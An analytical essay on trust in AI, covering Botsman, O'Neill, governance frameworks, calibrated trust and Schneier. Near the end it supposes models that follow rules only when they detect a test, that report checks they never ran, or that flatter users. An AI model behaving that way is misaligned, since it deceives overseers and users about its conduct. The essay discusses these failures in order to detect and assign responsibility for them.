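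This makes Botsman's switch between "benevolence" and "empathy" in her list of traits matter more for AI than it did for babysitters. She told Jay Clouse, host of Creator Science, that benevolence includes knowing how to set up the actions and systems that support someone. The kind of empathy she grants AI requires only well-chosen words. To judge benevolence, a user would have to look at the company and what it does when someone in distress needs more than a kind reply.

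### Does transparency increase trust?

Companies and politicians often promise to make algorithms more transparent so that people will trust them. Botsman thinks this misunderstands trust. If a company shows people exactly how its system works, less is unknown to them, so by her definition they need less trust. She told TIME that a society that always turns to transparency has "kind of given up on trust".

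On the Futures Podcast, Botsman illustrates this with a friend who says her marriage is very trusting but who checks her husband's emails and messages. The friend calls this transparency, but Botsman thinks it shows the opposite of trust. She told Creator Science that the same goes for parents who put trackers on their children. She also said she had changed her mind on the subject, having once given a TED talk about making the world more transparent.

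Botsman also argues that promises of transparency can backfire. A boss who promises total openness and then won't reveal a colleague's bonus may be trusted less than before. A platform that explains its algorithm may leave users with more questions than they had. She thinks people who ask for transparency usually want to know why someone made a decision, and that an organisation can tell them without disclosing everything.

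O'Neill had attacked the fashion for transparency in 2002. She observed that trust seemed to have declined as openness increased, and that relatives who trust each other don't disclose everything about their money or their love lives. "I think that deception is the real enemy of trust," she said. Openness removes secrecy but does much less to prevent lies. People who know their words will become public may massage the truth, as when employers write bland references.

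Botsman told Creator Science, "Secrecy isn't the enemy of trust. It's deception." O'Neill's line is so similar that Botsman may well have got the idea from her, though she doesn't mention O'Neill in the interview. Botsman's example is a business that collects people's information without telling them how it plans to use it. By that standard, Amazon could keep Alexa's code secret and still deal honestly with parents, as long as it told them what the speaker records and when a suggestion is an advertisement.

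Their objections to transparency still differ. Botsman mainly argues that when transparency works, people find out what they wanted to know and no longer need to trust. O'Neill is mostly concerned with cases where it fails because people get a flood of information they can't assess and are no better able to tell who is honest. If O'Neill is right about a particular case, the unknown hasn't shrunk, and Botsman's main argument doesn't apply. This is probably true of many disclosures about AI, since most parents, for example, would learn little about Alexa from reading its code.

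O'Neill's alternative is information that people can trace to a source and check. She says this can give them confidence about placing or refusing trust. This is a problem for Botsman's claim that transparency only reduces the need for trust.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours on scans, and publishes an independent test in which it missed three in every hundred tumours. A patient who reads this has better grounds for confidence in the program, but she still doesn't know whether it has missed a tumour on her own scan. If she goes ahead with more confidence than before, transparency has increased her trust by Botsman's own definition. If the program had missed thirty in every hundred, the same transparency would rightly have lowered her trust.

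Botsman's position allows for disclosure that helps people judge a system whose results they still can't foresee. She told TIME that the alternative to reducing the unknown is to increase people's confidence in it, and that confidence comes from believing that an organisation knows what it is doing and has good motives. People need some reason to believe that, and evidence of competence or honesty is the obvious one. Her argument is against disclosure that settles what was in doubt, as when the wife reads the messages.

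The marriage is also a misleading model for AI because people want trust in a marriage for its own sake. A wife who checks up on her husband instead of trusting him has lost something, even if he is never unfaithful. Few people want to trust a computer that sets drug doses for its own sake; they want the right dose. If the hospital sets a limit that the computer can't exceed, patients don't need to trust it as much, and nobody loses anything worth keeping. Where a mistake could kill someone, reducing the need for trust is often the better aim.

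Botsman accepts part of this. When TIME asked whether the answer was to change behaviour rather than add guardrails, she said "You need both", but added that regulation doesn't always restore confidence. In a pandemic-era interview with the identity-technology company Innovatrics, she said regulation plays a "critical role" because it makes harm less likely and less severe. She also wanted regulation to hold companies responsible when something goes wrong, and thought it had been very weak at this.

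Botsman sees a drawback to removing uncertainty wherever possible. She told Creator Science that people who can track their taxi and never get lost become less able to tolerate the unknown and less confident about taking risks. She gives no data for this. Uncertainty may benefit a teenager finding the way home without a phone, but it doesn't benefit a patient whose drug dose nobody checked.

Controls don't remove the need for trust entirely. O'Neill pointed out that auditors and examiners may be untrustworthy too. The patient who no longer has to trust the dosing computer still has to trust the people who set its limit, whom she will probably never meet.

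## How an AI governance framework used the definition, and whether AI can be trusted at all

By the early 2020s the European Commission, Google, Microsoft and many others had published ethical principles for AI. In *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, Choung, David and Seberger (2023) argue that such principles are not put into practice without a structure for governing AI, and they propose one centred on trust. They start from Botsman's definition, that trust "in the broadest sense" is a confident relationship with the unknown. AI has unknown dimensions, so people will need trust to get its benefits and limit its risks, and that trust depends on effective governance.

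The framework has three levels, governments, corporations and citizens, and the authors find each too weak to govern AI alone. Governments had agreed on many principles, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce them on technology firms, and the United States had passed no major law specifically about AI. Companies had written their own policies without clear standards for practice or anyone inside to assess them. The authors suggest certifying developers, auditing systems and setting up review boards like those that universities use for research. Citizens can demand better, but most know little about the risks, and the authors call relying on them alone "unrealistic and even unfair". The authors expect companies to do most of the work, under pressure from the law and the public.

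Software that screens job applicants, one of the framework's examples, shows why the levels depend on each other. A government can forbid the software to favour men, but the law has little effect unless someone checks the scores. The company can pay an auditor to check them. It is more likely to do so if the law requires it or if applicants complain, which they won't do unless they learn that a program rejected them.

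### A change of definition

On the psychology of trust, Choung and colleagues mention Botsman's phrase before turning to Rousseau's definition, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable. They then describe the account by Mayer and his colleagues, in which people judge others by ability, integrity and benevolence, and discuss these qualities alongside those that earlier researchers had proposed for technology in general and for automation.

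| People | Technology | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Functionality | Performance |
| Integrity | Reliability | Process |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | Purpose |

The terms in the top row match well, since a competent accountant and a functional spreadsheet can both do the sums. The other rows match less well. Reliability here means that a technology operates consistently, but a device that thieves fit to a cash machine to copy people's cards may also operate consistently. Duenser and Douglas (2023) explain in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that helpfulness means a product is user-friendly and has help functions. A betting app can have an excellent help page and still be bad for the person using it. "Purpose" is closer to benevolence because it covers what the designers intended.

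Choung and colleagues don't think either of the technology columns fits AI as it stands, because AI systems learn, make decisions and reflect their designers' values. They also cite research in which questions written to measure trust in people worked better than questions about technology when the technology seemed human. They conclude that trust in AI has components of both trust in people and trust in technology.

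Their final framework returns to the three qualities for people and assigns ethical requirements to each, drawing on guidelines from the European Commission's expert group. Competence covers safety, robustness, accountability and explainability. Integrity covers fairness, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. Benevolence covers human autonomy, social justice, and social and environmental well-being. For the hiring software, competence would include working properly on unusual CVs, and integrity would include treating men and women alike. Benevolence is vaguer, but it might mean giving applicants a way to challenge the result. The authors think competence and integrity may be enough for now, but that in future "machines must be trained to be benevolent".

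These requirements concern whether AI deserves trust, which Botsman's definition leaves open, so the framework would be the same without it. The definition is more useful in the introduction. Because it doesn't specify another party, the introduction can discuss governments, companies and an unfamiliar technology before establishing who is trusting whom. "In the broadest sense" is a fair description of that use.

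Starting from Botsman's definition has a drawback, though. The framework reports that trust in institutions has fallen and says the logical response is to build systems that "instill confidence". O'Neill would object that this helps only if the systems deserve the confidence, which the framework's own list of requirements is meant to ensure.

Few researchers or policymakers seem to have used Botsman's phrase in 2025 or 2026. It appears mostly in her own interviews and in popular writing, such as Transcendent Living's *Learning to Trust Without Becoming a Fool*, which calls it "a useful sentence for an anxious age". That may be because people who write rules for AI mainly need to know what makes a system trustworthy. But "trustworthy AI" has become a common policy goal without a widely agreed definition, according to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on discussions among institute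 leaders at George Washington University.

### Calibrated trust

The main alternative is calibrated trust, automation researchers' goal that people trust a system as much as it deserves. Philosophers have a similar idea called well-grounded trust, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

A radiologist who accepts a program's reading of 95 out of 100 scans is probably too cautious if the program is right about 99 out of 100, and trusts it too much if it is right about 80. Even if it is right about 95, she may be overruling it on the wrong five. To find out, someone has to test the program on scans with known diagnoses.

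Botsman's definition covers only the radiologist's side of this comparison: she is confident, and she doesn't know whether the next reading will be right. It doesn't measure how good the program is, so Botsman has to rely on the four traits for that.

The measure also has to be independent of what users think. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that some scholars treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute and others as the trusting person's perception. Trust can be shown to be misplaced only if trustworthiness is objective. If trustworthiness were whatever people perceived, Doris would have been trustworthy until the car disappeared. The review also found that researchers concentrate on technical qualities, and that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means. A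 company that chooses its own tests could easily conclude that its customers' trust is well calibrated even when it isn't.

Measuring people's trust is not simple either. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that questionnaires often mix questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable. People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. If they really were less confident in the AI, they trusted it less by Botsman's definition, but judged by their behaviour, which is the evidence O'Neill prefers, they trusted the two about equally.

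Making a system more trustworthy won't necessarily make people trust it the right amount. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust alongside AI ethics principles, 108 of which dealt with transparency and explainability. Many of these papers assumed that such features build trust, but the evidence was thin and didn't always support that assumption. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people's trust in chatbots is often stronger, quicker to form and less well calibrated than their trust in industrial automation, which they rarely see as a social agent.

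### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

All this assumes that people can trust an AI system. By Botsman's definition they can, since anything can be the unknown. Many philosophers would say that people only rely on AI, as they rely on a ladder. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, real trust requires that the other party can act out of good will or respond to a commitment, and AI can do neither. One critic they quote calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Botsman's parents could reasonably feel betrayed by Doris. A driver whose satnav sends him down a farm track may be just as angry, but he has not been betrayed, because a satnav has no obligations to him.

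Philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance can still accept that trust involves confidence. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, treats confidence as one component of trust. If a friend who never follows through on his plans promises to climb Everest with you, you can't trust him to do it, because you don't believe he will. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023) separates trust from confidence more sharply. A passenger can be confident that a ferry will be on time because it was on time yesterday, even if nothing depends on it. Botsman would agree that confidence without risk isn't trust. The philosophers would go further and say that even a very confident passenger in a self-driving car, with plenty at stake, is only relying on the car.

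Using the word "trust" for AI may affect whom people blame. Duenser and Douglas warn that if people see AI as having intentions, they may hold it responsible for its decisions, which lets its developers avoid responsibility. AI can also weaken users' own sense of responsibility. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them.

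Schneier makes a narrower objection in *AI and Trust* (2023), distinguishing interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's character and intentions, from social trust, which lets people deal with strangers because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. You rely on interpersonal trust when you ask a friend to take a package across town, and on social trust when you pay the Post Office to do it. Airline passengers don't know the pilot, but they trust the airline to put someone trained and rested in the cockpit. Social trust is much like Botsman's institutional trust.

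Schneier worries that people will treat AI as a friend when it is a service. A chatbot that recommends a hotel sounds like a well-travelled acquaintance, but the company behind it may be taking a commission. He thinks companies want people to make this mistake, and have chosen human-like interfaces partly for that reason. He thinks AI can still be a trustworthy service if governments regulate the companies that control it. Botsman's definition doesn't capture this mistake, because someone who takes the chatbot for a friend may be just as confident in it as someone who takes it for a booking service.

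Everett and colleagues reply to the philosophers that even if AI can't really take part in a relationship of trust, people respond to it as though it could. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Because people also infer motives and character, they distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. In another preprint, which compared 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps and morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones.

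This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't refute the objection, and Everett and colleagues don't claim it does. Many people could be making the same mistake. The evidence also makes Schneier's worry more pressing, because people who see character in a machine may well take it for a friend.

There are other ways to answer the philosophers. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025), which discusses diabetes apps, separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability to risk, but trust in AI doesn't require the machine to have human characteristics. The philosophers might reply that this only renames reliance. Duenser and Douglas suggest instead that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. On this view, a woman with diabetes relies on her app to calculate a dose, and trusts the company to correct mistakes and not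 to sell her readings.

The second answer is more useful, because she learns from it that she needs to find out about the company as well as the app. But an honest company can still supply an app that gives bad advice. Duenser and Douglas note that systems that learn from data are more likely than other software to behave in ways nobody anticipated.

### The four traits in a language model

Botsman meant her four traits for people and organisations, but they can also be applied, as an illustration, to the language models of late 2026. The judgements are not hers. Her list suits the purpose because a list that Mehrotra and colleagues quote from the researcher Bertram Malle contains close matches for all four traits and adds transparency.

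Competence and reliability are the easiest to test. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

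So the best models could do the tasks, but not reliably. Even a low error rate adds up. If a model reads an invoice correctly 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will read four in a row correctly only about 89 per cent of the time. The exam is harder for models than everyday use would be, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Botsman's question "to do what?" applies to reliability as well as competence. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a model that miscounts mugs may be much more reliable with text.

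The results also show a problem with matching reliability to integrity, as Choung and colleagues do. A model that counts the mugs correctly three times and wrongly the fourth is unreliable, but it hasn't been dishonest. Botsman puts reliability under capability, which fits this case better.

Some inconsistency does look like a failure of integrity. A model that followed its rules only when it detected a test would be behaving much as Doris did in front of the parents. One that reported running a check it had never run would also be failing on integrity. Researchers can look for such failures without deciding whether a model has motives, by comparing its report with a record of what it did, or its behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in one that is hard to recognise. But a false statement may only show that the model is bad at the task, even though Everett and colleagues say that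 such statements have given products like ChatGPT a reputation for "lying".

Benevolence is harder to define. In a model's behaviour, it could mean serving the user's interests even when the user hasn't stated them or would rather hear something else. The man who asks about his mole may want reassurance, but a benevolent answer might be that he should see a doctor. His impression of the chatbot isn't enough to show whether it is benevolent. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint suggesting that people see sycophantic AI tools as more intelligent and more moral.

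There is a good case that both traits belong to the developer. Suppose a travel company tells a model to favour hotels that pay commission and not to tell customers. Another company could use the same model to give honest advice, so it would be odd to blame the model alone for the deception. The travel company chose the instructions and takes the commission, and customers can sue it.

But looking only at the company would miss some failures. A developer may sincerely want its model to give users honest advice and still produce one that flatters them, if it trains the model on ratings from people who like to be agreed with. It makes more sense to test whether the model behaves honestly and helpfully, and to hold the people who build and run it responsible for their motives and for what the model does.

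Schneier suggests one way of doing the latter. Doctors, lawyers and accountants need to know a great deal about their clients' private affairs, so the law requires them to act in those clients' best interests. A lawyer has this duty whether or not she likes her client. Schneier wants a similar duty for those who hold people's data, and thinks AI assistants make it more urgent. If the travel company had this duty, it would, like O'Neill's sock shop, have something to lose by treating customers badly, because it would risk a penalty whenever it steered them towards a worse hotel for the commission.
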